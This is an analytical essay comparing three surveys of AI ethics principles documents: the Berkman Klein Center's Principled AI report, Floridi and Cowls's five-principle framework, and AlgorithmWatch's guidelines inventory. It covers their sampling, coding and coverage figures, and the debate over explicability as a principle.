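# Three surveys of AI principles: Berkman Klein's Principled AI, Floridi and Cowls's five principles, and AlgorithmWatch's inventory

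## Why AI principles were collected and compared, and three ways of doing it

A principles document is a published statement of how people ought to develop, use or govern artificial intelligence in general. Issuers call these documents principles, guidelines, charters, declarations or tenets, and the name is a poor guide to the contents. Between 2016 and 2020 governments, companies, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups published well over a hundred of these documents, and researchers soon began to collect and compare them. Three of these efforts are worth comparing because their methods differ. A team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, led by Jessica Fjeld, read a few dozen documents closely and charted the themes they share. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and his co-author Josh Cowls took six documents and asked whether a handful of concepts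 could cover them all. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making, listed as many guidelines as it could find and asked whether anyone could enforce them.

### Three principles documents

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders took part, later reported that the conference's main product was a list of 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on the longer term, including machines that improve themselves. Most are one sentence long. The seventh, on "failure transparency", reads in full: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." It doesn't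 specify who must be able to ascertain this, how quickly, or what follows if they can't.

Google wrote its principles of June 2018 in response to the outcry over its contract with the US Department of Defense under Project Maven, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The company set itself seven objectives, including being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias, and building and testing for safety. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It described the seven objectives as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

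The third example comes from governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, convened more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles, on inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. Five recommendations on national policy follow. Forty-two countries adopted the text that day, according to the National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019). The G20 drew its own AI principles from it a month later.

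The Asilomar list is a statement by individuals about what their field should do, and anyone may sign it. Google's principles are promises about its own conduct. The OECD's principles are advice to states and, through them, to everyone who builds or runs an AI system. Anyone comparing principles documents has to decide early on whether to group such different kinds together.

### Soft law

None of the three is law. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant applies the term to principles, private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct and certification programmes, and expects soft law to fill the gap in AI governance for the time being. An organisation can adopt soft law at once and amend it quickly, both advantages over legislation.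 *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) makes this point in its favour but also records the complaint that voluntary codes are tokenistic.

Principles that are easy to amend can be weakened as well as updated. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google rewrote its principles in February 2025 and removed those promises, which it could do without anyone's permission. The OECD revised its principles in 2023 and 2024, and they have supplied wording for binding law without becoming binding themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still classes them as soft law, now with 47 adherents, and notes that the European Union's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

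Organizations can enforce a guideline even when no court can, which matters for AlgorithmWatch's work. A professional association may expel a member who breaks its code, and a certifier may withdraw a certificate. "Soft" describes a guideline's relation to the state, not how firmly the issuer holds itself or its members to it.

### The wave, and the reasons for it

Nobody knows exactly how many AI principles documents there are, because every count depends on what it includes. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives 117 for the years 2015 to 2020, from a list kept by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston. *Soft law 2.0* gives 634 by the end of 2019, but that figure covers soft-law programmes of every kind dedicated to AI governance, not just principles documents.

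The counts agree much better on timing. Jobin and colleagues date 88% of their documents to after 2016. Tech Monitor reported that about 90% of the 634 programmes compiled by a team at Arizona State University began between 2017 and 2019. In the first version of AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, all but about ten of the dated documents came from 2018 or 2019. Research and professional organisations were among the earliest issuers, according to the AI Index, and private companies had issued the most by 2020. In Jobin and colleagues' set of 84 documents, governmental agencies issued almost as many as companies did, 18 compared with 19.

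To explain the timing, Jobin and colleagues point to public fears that AI would take jobs, serve malicious users, escape accountability or spread bias unnoticed. Governments and international bodies responded by appointing expert committees, in Brussels, Singapore and London and at the OECD, and often commissioned them to draft policy documents. Companies that depended on AI had their own reasons to respond, as Google did after Project Maven. The existing lists also prompted more. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, observes that organisations felt pressure to publish their own declarations for fear of seeming left behind.

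A less charitable explanation is that principles were a way to keep regulators out. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* states that in many cases organisations used their internal guidance to argue that hard law was unnecessary. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) says that organisations usually have a mixture of motives, including changing their own practice, influencing debate outside, competing with rivals and signalling leadership. That seems the safer reading, and it limits what any survey of texts can find out, because two companies can publish the same sentence about fairness for entirely different reasons.

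### What worried the people who compared them

Floridi and Cowls (2019) argue in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* that the many sets of AI principles are either similar, which makes most of them redundant, or significantly different, which causes confusion. Either way, lawmakers and standards bodies must sort through them before they can build on them. The worst outcome, they thought, would be a "market for principles", in which organisations choose the list they find most appealing.

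Floridi had already named this practice "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks or mixes available principles to justify what it already does, instead of changing its behaviour to meet a public standard. For example, a manufacturer of guided weapons could have endorsed the OECD's five principles in 2019, since none of them concerns weapons, but it could not have adopted Google's 2018 list without giving up its business.

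Floridi argues that organisations can shop for principles even if the lists largely agree, so evidence of agreement would not remove the worry. He holds that much of the variety is a matter of wording, but that loose and overlapping language still lets each organisation interpret its chosen principles as it likes. This makes it hard to tell whether two companies follow the same principles, and so hard to compare them or hold them to account. The argument is plausible, but it is about incentives, and Floridi names no organisation that chose its principles in this way. Identifying one would require knowing what it did before it published them.

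Fjeld's starting point was more practical. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, she recalls that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of principles every other day, and they piled up in browser tabs and printouts. She noticed recurring vocabulary but could not tell how similar the documents were or which were the outliers, and she wanted "some kind of yardstick". Her colleague Hilligoss (2019) writes in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* that the team asked whether the documents were wildly divergent or had enough in common to suggest that norms were emerging. Some issuers wrote in the language of ethics and others drew on human rights law, and the team also asked whether this affected the content.

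AlgorithmWatch became interested in the documents through a dispute over how to regulate automated decision-making. A standard for judging their content would not have been enough for its purposes, because even a well-written principle doesn't protect people unless it is applied.

### Coding and sampling

Researchers compare documents that use different words by coding them, which means reading each text and assigning its passages to categories from a fixed list. They can then count how many documents have passages in each category.

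The idea that people should be able to contest a machine's decision shows why comparing AI principles is useful and why it is difficult. Google promised opportunities for "appeal" under accountability, while the OECD puts the ability to challenge a system's output under transparency and explainability. A reader who compared only the headings would miss this shared commitment. A coder who reads the passages will catch it, but must then assign it to a theme. When Jobin and colleagues coded their 84 documents, they counted terms such as "redress" and "challenge" towards a third theme, justice and fairness. Each choice is defensible, but each changes the totals, so a theme can look more or less popular depending on where the researcher drew its borders. A simple count of documents also doesn't measure emphasis, since one clause on privacy counts as much as a chapter.

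The other decision is which documents to read. The Berkman Klein team and Floridi and Cowls used purposive sampling, deliberately choosing documents with their standing in mind. Researchers on AI principles could hardly sample at random, as opinion pollsters do, because nobody had a complete list to draw from, and a random draw would have given a start-up's web page the same chance of selection as the OECD's recommendation. Purposive sampling keeps the important texts in, but its percentages describe only the chosen documents, whereas those from a random sample hold for the whole population within a margin of error. If nine in ten of the chosen documents mention a subject, we can't infer how many of the rest do, and a different choice of prominent documents might have given a different figure.

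Floridi and Cowls stated their selection criteria explicitly. A document had to be no more than three years old, concern AI and society as a whole rather than a single industry, and come from a reputable organisation with many kinds of stakeholders and at least national scope. The Asilomar principles qualified, but Google's would not, because they are the work of one company.

AlgorithmWatch tried to avoid selection by including whatever it could find and inviting the public to send more, but the size of the inventory doesn't remove the bias. In *Launch of our 'AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory'*, AlgorithmWatch concedes that the list must lack documents in languages its staff could not read and documents that their issuers had not announced widely.

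### The order of events

Timing explains some of the differences between the three projects. In November 2018 AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI in which Floridi and Cowls both took part, published an ethical framework with five principles. On 8 April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the HLEG guidelines), and AlgorithmWatch launched its inventory the same month. In May, Floridi cited the inventory as evidence that more than 70 recommendations had appeared in two years.

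The Berkman Klein team released a draft chart of 32 documents on 7 June 2019 and asked for comments. Floridi and Cowls's article appeared in the summer 2019 issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The six documents it compares date from 2017 and 2018. The HLEG guidelines and the OECD's text came too late to be included, so Floridi and Cowls could only check them against their framework afterwards. The full Berkman Klein report followed on 15 January 2020 and covered 36 documents. AlgorithmWatch revised its inventory in April 2020 and kept it open to submissions until April 2024, when it no longer had the means to maintain it.

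The Berkman Klein team found eight themes that recur across its documents, and Fjeld called this convergence a main takeaway in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020). Floridi and Cowls concluded that five principles cover everything in their six documents. Haas and Gießler of AlgorithmWatch reported in *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020) that only ten of more than 160 guidelines had practical enforcement mechanisms.

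| Project | Documents | How the researchers chose them | What they recorded about each | Question the design can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center | 36 (32 in the draft chart) | Deliberately, for influence and variety | Issuer, date, audience, geographical scope, references to human rights, and the principles it contains | What do the texts mention? |
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | By three criteria: recent, about AI and society as a whole, from a reputable multi-stakeholder body | Its principles (47 across the six documents), matched to five broad ones | Can a few concepts hold them all? |
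| Haas and Gießler, for AlgorithmWatch | More than 160 in April 2020 | Whatever staff found or the public submitted, leaving out legislation | Issuer, country, year, sector, and a label for how binding it is | Can anyone enforce them? |

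## Coding thirty-six documents: the Berkman Klein report

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a white paper with a large chart, compared 36 prominent documents side by side and reported "a growing consensus around eight key thematic trends". It also divided the eight themes into 47 finer categories. The documents have much less in common at that level, but readers tend to quote the consensus without mentioning this.

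### Choosing the documents

The team included normative statements about AI in general, whatever their titles. It excluded legislation, documents about a single technology (such as a code of conduct for facial recognition), and calls for one particular action (such as a petition to ban autonomous weapons).

The rules make the remaining documents comparable, but excluding the specific texts also removed some of the places where disagreement was most likely to appear. Anyone who writes a code for facial recognition has to take a position on facial recognition, whereas someone writing a general document can endorse fairness without saying how it applies.

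To find documents, the researchers used search engines, followed citations and asked colleagues at the Berkman Klein Center. They worked in five languages. They acknowledge that their early finds leaned towards the United States and the European Union. The final set also includes documents from China, Japan, India and Dubai, among others, but they found none from Africa.

Because the team wanted influential documents, it ended up with some that had influenced each other. The G20's principles, for instance, follow the OECD's so closely that the chart shows the two as one entry. Their agreement is not evidence that separate groups reached the same view.

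### From passages to codes, and from codes to themes

The team met to decide whether each document qualified, and then one member read and coded it by hand. That person also recorded other details, up to 80 data points per document according to Hilligoss. The researchers drew the codes from the documents instead of starting from a theory of ethics, and after about twenty documents they had a stable list of 47. The report calls these codes "principles", but "code" is clearer because the documents are also made of principles. Finally, the team sorted the codes into eight themes.

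Because one person coded each document, the results depend heavily on that person's judgment. Researchers usually check for this by having two people code the same texts separately and calculating how often they agree, correcting for chance agreement. Fjeld and colleagues report no such test, so we can't tell how many entries in the chart would change if a different team member had read the document. The check is laborious but feasible. For *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) had two people code each of 112 documents and spent more than 40 hours discussing the differences. They also put their database online. The Berkman Klein team promised in June 2019 to publish its dataset, but in the final report they offer it only on request.

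Because the list of codes was fixed early, a later document can score only on subjects that earlier documents raised. Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) contains a principle of fair competition, under which no country or company should exploit a dominant position in AI or data. Fjeld and colleagues admit that it fits badly into their scheme. If other late documents also raised new subjects, the coding would tend to hide them and make the late documents look more like the early ones than they are.

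Principled AI also describes its grouping of codes into themes as subjective. It splits the idea of contesting a machine's decision between two themes, with the ability to appeal under accountability and human review of an automated decision under human control of technology. Moving the ability to appeal to human control could only raise that theme's coverage, which is one of the two lowest. Accountability would lose little coverage, since the same documents could still count under its nine other codes.

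### The eight themes

A theme's coverage is the share of the 36 documents that contain at least one of its codes.

| Theme | Codes in the theme | Documents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | 36 | 100% |
| Privacy | 8 | 35 | 97% |
| Accountability | 10 | 35 | 97% |
| Transparency and explainability | 8 | 34 | 94% |
| Safety and security | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| Professional responsibility | 5 | 28 | 78% |
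| Human control of technology | 3 | 25 | 69% |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | 25 | 69% |

The theme of professional responsibility covers the duties of people who build AI, such as accuracy, scientific integrity and attention to long-term effects. Promotion of human values covers the ends that AI should serve, including benefit to society and wide access to the technology.

Based on the documents column, the average document covers just under seven of the eight themes, which is high for texts by companies, ministries, trade unions and campaign groups on several continents. The order of neighbouring themes means little, because each document accounts for nearly three percentage points. For example, only one document separates safety and security from professional responsibility.

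### How one clause can cover a theme

The privacy theme appears in 97% of the documents, but the codes within it suggest less agreement on how AI systems should treat personal data. Only nine documents (25%) mention consent, and only two (6%) mention a right to have one's data erased. At least 26 documents therefore count towards the privacy theme without mentioning consent.

Three documents described earlier show how this happens. In its 2018 principles, Google promised people an opportunity for notice and consent. The Asilomar list gives people a right to access, manage and control the data they generate. The OECD's 2019 principles include privacy and data protection in a list of values that those who build and run AI should respect, but don't mention consent. Each document would count once towards the privacy theme, but a company could comply with the OECD's wording while doing things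 that Google's wording, taken seriously, would rule out.

Privacy is typical in this respect. Each of the eight themes appears in most of the documents, but only 13 of the 47 more specific codes appear in at least half, and 17 appear in fewer than a fifth.

Part of the difference in coverage comes from the number of codes in each theme. Suppose a theme has *k* codes, and each code appears in a share *p* of the documents, independently of the others. The theme's coverage is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 20%, a theme with three codes has a coverage of 49% and a theme with ten codes has a coverage of 89%, even though all the codes are equally common. Real codes aren't independent, because a document that discusses consent is more likely to discuss control over data as well. This narrows the gap between large and small themes but doesn't eliminate it.

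The table fits this pattern. The four themes with six or more codes have the four highest figures, and the two themes with three codes tie for the lowest. Accountability has the most codes, ranging from impact assessments and auditing to legal liability, new regulation and environmental responsibility. At least one of these codes appears in 97% of the documents, while the word "accountability" or "accountable" appears in 69%. The other ten documents in the theme are included because they contain a related idea.

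Causation could also run the other way. The team may have needed ten codes for accountability because the documents contained more about it, in which case the high coverage reflects real interest. Both explanations are probably true, and the published percentages can't separate them, so they don't show that accountability matters more than human control to the organizations that issued the documents.

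The chart is more informative than percentages such as "97%", which don't show how much of a theme each document covers. It is laid out like a wheel, with a spoke for each document and a ring for each theme. The dot where a spoke crosses a ring grows with the share of the theme's codes that the document contains, so a document with six of the eight privacy codes gets a larger dot than a document with one. Fjeld and colleagues warn readers to compare dots only within a ring, because the themes have different numbers of codes.

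A document can leave out a principle without opposing it, so the low figures aren't evidence of disagreement. Only 6% of the documents include a right to erasure, for example, but European law already gave people that right in many circumstances when most of them appeared, so a European issuer might have seen no need to repeat it. Short documents also leave out nearly everything.

The high figures are best read as agreement about which topics a statement on AI should cover. All 36 documents address fairness or discrimination, and nearly all address privacy. Jobin and colleagues, who studied a larger set, similarly found convergence on five principles but substantive divergence over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to implement them. Fjeld and colleagues also report divergence, and most of their report goes through the 47 codes and spells out differences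 in wording and scope that the headline figures leave out.

### Human rights

The team recorded separately whether each document referred to human rights. Twenty-three of the 36 (64%) do, and five use international human rights as the framework for the whole text. The Toronto Declaration, launched in 2018 by Amnesty International and the campaign group Access Now, takes this approach. It starts from the duties of states and companies under human rights law and works out what they imply for machine learning.

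A reference to human rights can be much briefer. Google's 2018 principles would qualify because the last item on the list of applications Google would not pursue was technologies whose purpose contravenes accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The breakdown by issuer surprised the authors. Seven of the eight private-sector documents refer to human rights, as do four of the five from civil society, but only six of the thirteen from governments. (Six of the remaining ten, from intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder bodies, also do.) One might have expected governments to come first, since states sign human rights treaties and have duties under them.

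In January 2020, VentureBeat called the private-sector figure an encouraging sign that companies weren't focused exclusively on profits, "at least on paper". That qualification is more important than the good news. The sample had only eight companies, which the team picked for prominence. If the thirteen references were distributed at random among the 21 company and government documents, the companies would get seven or more about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. It is also easy to mention rights without saying much about them. Schiff and colleagues found that only one in five private-sector documents went beyond a cursory mention of a law, compared with more than half of public-sector documents.

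The low figure for governments seems to have held up better. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national strategies published up to 2025 and found that 68 included ethical use of AI among their principles, but only 23 included human rights among their goals. Their test is stricter, since a strategy can refer to human rights without making them a goal. Still, governments seem more willing to promise ethical AI than to mention rights that their citizens could hold them to.

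The final report's count of 23 documents that refer to human rights is higher than the team's draft would suggest. When the team released its draft chart of 32 documents in June 2019, Hilligoss wrote that "just under half" of them referenced human rights, which means at most 15. The final set has four more documents, so the total could have risen only to 19 without changes to the earlier coding. Assuming that the original 32 all stayed in the set, the team must have changed its mind about at least four of them, either because it reread them or because it widened what counted as a reference. There is nothing improper in correcting a draft, but whether a text mentions human rights is about as easy a question as a coder faces. If the answer could change for four documents in seven months, harder judgements, such as whether a passage is about "responsible design", must be uncertain as well.

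### The "normative core"

Fjeld and colleagues observed that the more recent documents tend to cover all eight themes. They took this as a sign that the conversation about AI principles "is beginning to converge", at least among the communities that wrote the documents. They also suggested that the eight themes may form a "normative core" for principle-based approaches to AI.

The evidence for this is the chart, which groups its spokes by type of issuer and orders each group from the earliest document to the latest. A reader can therefore check whether the later spokes in a group have more dots. The report contains no count of themes by year and no correlation between date and coverage. It is also impossible to tell from the eight coverage figures how many documents cover all eight themes. The number can't exceed 25, because each of the two least common themes appears in only 25 documents,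 but it could be much lower.

Principled AI is more careful with the same data elsewhere. The researchers expected references to human rights to become more common over time but found no such trend, which they attributed to the small number of documents and the short period they span. The same limits apply to the themes. The growth in coverage of the themes may have been strong enough to show up in a small sample where a weaker trend would not, but judging that would take the figures by year.

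Fairness is in every document, privacy and accountability are each missing from one, and transparency is missing from two, so newer documents had almost no room to improve on these four themes. If later documents are more complete, it must be mostly because they more often mention the other four: safety and security, professional responsibility, human control and human values.

Convergence is one explanation for that, and length is another. A longer document has more chances to match a code, and one match is enough for a theme to count as covered. In Schiff and colleagues' collection, private-sector documents averaged 14 pages, public-sector documents 39, and documents from non-governmental organisations 46. Several of the most substantial texts came late, among them the HLEG guidelines of April 2019. Grouping the spokes by issuer partly addresses this problem, but a long government document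 from 2019 may still cover more themes than a short one from 2017 merely because it is longer.

Borrowing is a third possibility, and it is harder to classify. By 2019 anyone drafting principles could read dozens of earlier sets, and a careful drafter would check that nothing obvious was missing. The texts would really converge, but the issuers' beliefs and intentions might not. When the G20 adopted the OECD's wording, it may have shared the OECD's beliefs and intentions or only borrowed the text.

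The phrase "normative core" is also too strong for the eight headings. A norm directs someone to do something, and "privacy" does that only when a document adds a requirement, such as that a company must ask for consent or delete data on request. Those requirements are at the level of the codes. The 13 codes that appear in at least half of the documents would be a better candidate for a core, though a smaller one, and some of them are also quite general.

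Fjeld and colleagues warn that wider coverage doesn't make a document better, because some themes matter more to one issuer and audience than to another. A company that builds only translation software might reasonably say little about human control and a great deal about bias. If their chart were used as a scorecard, the company's gaps would place it below a rival that had copied out all eight headings.

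## Condensing six documents: Floridi and Cowls's five principles

Whereas the Berkman Klein team drew its categories from the documents it read, Floridi and Cowls started largely from existing ones. They took four principles that medical ethicists had used for decades, compared them with six documents on AI, and added a fifth, explicability, to cover what they thought the four left out.

The framework is older than their 2019 article. In June 2018, Cowls and Floridi published *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, which identified the same five principles in five documents. That November, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) added a sixth document and 20 policy recommendations but kept the same five headings.

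### Six documents and 47 statements

The six documents are:

- the Asilomar principles of January 2017
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which followed a forum at the University of Montreal in November 2017
- the general principles in the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (December 2017), a treatise that 250 people helped to write for the IEEE, an engineers' professional association
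- a statement of March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission
- five principles for an AI code that a committee of the UK House of Lords proposed in April 2018
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

All six meet the criteria of recency, breadth and standing described earlier, though Floridi and Cowls don't claim that they were the only documents that qualified. They also interpret the requirement for a multi-stakeholder organisation loosely, since a House of Lords committee is multi-stakeholder only in that it heard evidence from many interested parties.

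The six documents contain 57 principles, of which Floridi and Cowls count 47. They include 18 of Asilomar's 23, omitting five about research, and three of the Partnership's eight tenets, omitting five about its own objectives as an organisation. The House of Lords committee supplies five, so the other three documents must supply 21. The June 2018 total without the Partnership was 44, which also gives 21 for those three documents (44 − 18 − 5).

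The Berkman Klein report also has 47 codes, but this is a coincidence. Its codes are categories that can each occur in many documents, while Floridi and Cowls's 47 are individual statements, some of which overlap.

The Asilomar principles alone account for 38% of the statements, even after the exclusions. One of the research principles that Floridi and Cowls set aside is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, which surely concerns society too. But it would have fitted easily under avoiding harm, so including it wouldn't have changed the result. A bigger limitation is that neither article lists all 47 statements with the principle assigned to each, so readers can check only the examples.

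### Four principles from medicine

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, traces their approach to the failures of an older medical morality. Those failures included the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis.

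Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means avoiding harm. Autonomy is a person's right to decide on their own treatment, and justice means distributing benefits and burdens fairly. Doctors and ethics committees have to work out what each principle requires in a given case and balance the principles when they conflict, as when a patient refuses a treatment that would save her life.

Floridi and Cowls borrowed these principles because they think bioethics is the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics, as both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. They found beneficence the easiest to spot. The House of Lords committee wanted AI developed "for the common good and the benefit of humanity". They put the Partnership's demand that AI operate "within secure constraints" under non-maleficence, along with privacy, which is a principle in five of the six documents.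 Privacy could just as easily have gone under autonomy, since Floridi and colleagues describe it as closely tied to people's control over their data.

The principle of justice covers several aims. The Montreal Declaration calls for eliminating discrimination, the Asilomar principles call for sharing AI's benefits, and only the EGE defends solidarity, including social insurance and healthcare.

Autonomy needed the most adaptation. Patients usually lose it involuntarily, when they become too ill to decide, whereas people who use AI hand over decisions willingly. Under the Asilomar principles, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Floridi and Cowls develop this into a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may hand over others for an overriding reason, such as the machine being better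 at the task, but they must be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

It isn't obvious who "people" are in this model. When a bank automates its lending, the bank chooses to delegate and the applicant has no say. Floridi and Cowls recognise that the power to delegate is unequal, and treat the consequences as a matter of justice. The model also seems more permissive than one of its sources, the House of Lords committee, which held that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings. A military commander who let a machine select targets, for good reasons and with the ability to take back control, would satisfy the model but break the committee's rule.

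### The case for explicability

Floridi and Cowls begin their argument for a fifth principle by asking whether, in the medical analogy, we are the patients who receive AI's treatment or the doctors who prescribe it. They answer that it depends on who "we" are. A small fraction of humanity develops AI, which is changing the lives of almost everyone else. Most people are therefore closer to patients, and they can't see what the treatment consists of, because at best only the most expert observers understand how these systems work.

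Explicability, which combines intelligibility and accountability, would correct this. Intelligibility means explaining how a system works, which Floridi and Cowls want done for lay people as well as experts. Accountability means establishing who is responsible for the way it works. Either can exist without the other. A company might accept liability for a system that nobody understands, or publish a clear algorithm and deny responsibility for what it does.

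Floridi and Cowls argue that each of the other principles needs explicability. To ensure that AI does good and avoids harm, people must understand what good or harm it is doing. To decide whether to delegate a decision, they must know how the AI would act in their place. And for AI to be just, they must know whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong, which requires some understanding of why it happened.

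The argument seems strongest for justice and weakest for beneficence. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps patients before anyone knows how it works, and a trial of an AI system could do the same. A system's long track record might also let people predict its behavior well enough to delegate to it sensibly.

Floridi and Cowls show which principles they found in each document:

| Document | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Justice | Explicability |
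|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| EGE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| House of Lords | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partnership on AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

They fill 27 of the 30 cells. The gaps are autonomy in the IEEE and Partnership documents, and justice in the IEEE's.

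Floridi and Cowls count all six documents as including explicability, but the documents' wording varies. Only the terms they quote from the IEEE, "transparency" and "accountability", cover both halves of the principle. They cite transparency for Asilomar and the EGE, "intelligibility" for the House of Lords, and "understandable and interpretable" for the Partnership. They count the Montreal Declaration without quoting any of its wording on explicability. In the 2018 version, they cited "accountability" for the EGE instead. As with the Berkman Klein themes, a document can apparently be counted if it covers only part of the principle.

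### A principle or a means?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a general requirement that AI be explicable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what made it. A rejected loan application calls for reasons whether a clerk or a computer rejected it, but a move in the board game Go doesn't. He thinks a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest doesn't need to explain itself either, because the operator still makes the decisions and a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than without the program. This assumes that operators don't come to rely on it. A principle that covered all AI would rule out such tools.

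Floridi and colleagues partly avoid this objection because their policy recommendation on explicability applies only to systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins responds to qualifications of this kind by arguing that once someone has specified which decisions need explaining, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

He also argues that to use an explanation, a person must know which considerations are acceptable grounds for the decision. Anyone who knows that, he says, could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. This seems wrong, because recognising a bad reason takes much less knowledge than listing all the good ones and weighing them. A loan officer can tell that skin colour is an unacceptable reason without being able to write a formula that predicts who will repay.

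Cortese and colleagues (2022), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, agree that explainability is often desirable but deny that it is a fifth principle. They regard it as something people need to apply the real principles, or as a demand that follows from them. In medicine, for example, a doctor who respects a patient's autonomy must explain the diagnosis, and a patient can't get a fair hearing on appeal without knowing the reasons for a decision. The objection is easier to make because Floridi and Cowls defend explicability mainly by what it does for the other four principles.

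Adams (2023) gives the fullest reply, focusing on medicine, in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*. He adapts a well-known case in which a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true only because doctors had admitted them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would send home some of the patients most in need of treatment. A knowledgeable doctor might notice this error, but an opaque model could contain others that nobody would notice. Adams thinks a doctor who knew this and used the model anyway would be acting irresponsibly, and that the foreseeable harm to patients with asthma is only part of what would be wrong. The case also weakens the comparison with drug trials, since the statistics were accurate but still misleading.

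Adams argues that the critics expect too much of a principle. Beauchamp and Childress originally placed principles midway between moral theories and practical decisions, and required only rough agreement on them from people who held different theories. Explicability meets that standard, he says, because any plausible theory requires professionals to understand the tools they are responsible for. He also points to an earlier proposal for a "mutuality principle", a duty to prevent conflicts among the four principles. Like explicability, it is about the other principles, and its proponent held that it couldn't be derived from them.

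This shows that "principle" can be stretched to include explicability. But Adams accepts that explicability is subordinate to the other four, which is much of what the critics wanted to establish. The remaining disagreement is about cases such as an opaque system that demonstrably saves lives. If explicability is only a means, good enough evidence from trials could take its place. If it has moral weight of its own, using the system is still wrong in one respect, even if the benefits justify it.

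Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, gives explicability some weight of its own by treating it as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. The duty serves people subject to a decision, who need good grounds for trusting it, and supports the autonomy of the people who make decisions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, also defends an explainability requirement but applies it to decisions, which people may be able to explain even when an opaque system helped them decide. Buijsman therefore agrees with Robbins about what the requirement should apply to, but does not ban opaque systems from important decisions.

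*Justifiability and AI* (2026) more directly challenges *AI4People*'s claim that explicability is critical to public trust. The paper distinguishes the reasons that actually produced an output from the reasons that support it, and argues that people can trust a model because of the supporting reasons alone. The pneumonia model is a hard case for this view, because its prediction about asthma would have looked well supported to anyone who had only the hospital's records.

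### Medicine as a model

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, where Floridi also worked, doubts that principles can do for AI what they did for medicine. He sees four differences:

- Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders.
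- Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and is now highly detailed, while the codes of the IEEE and the ACM, the main association of computer scientists, are short and theoretical.
- Hospitals have tested ways to apply principles, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases. Researchers have tried methods for building values into software mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.
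- A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member, but a programmer can go on working without it.

He supports the last point with evidence about codes of ethics. One study found that the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

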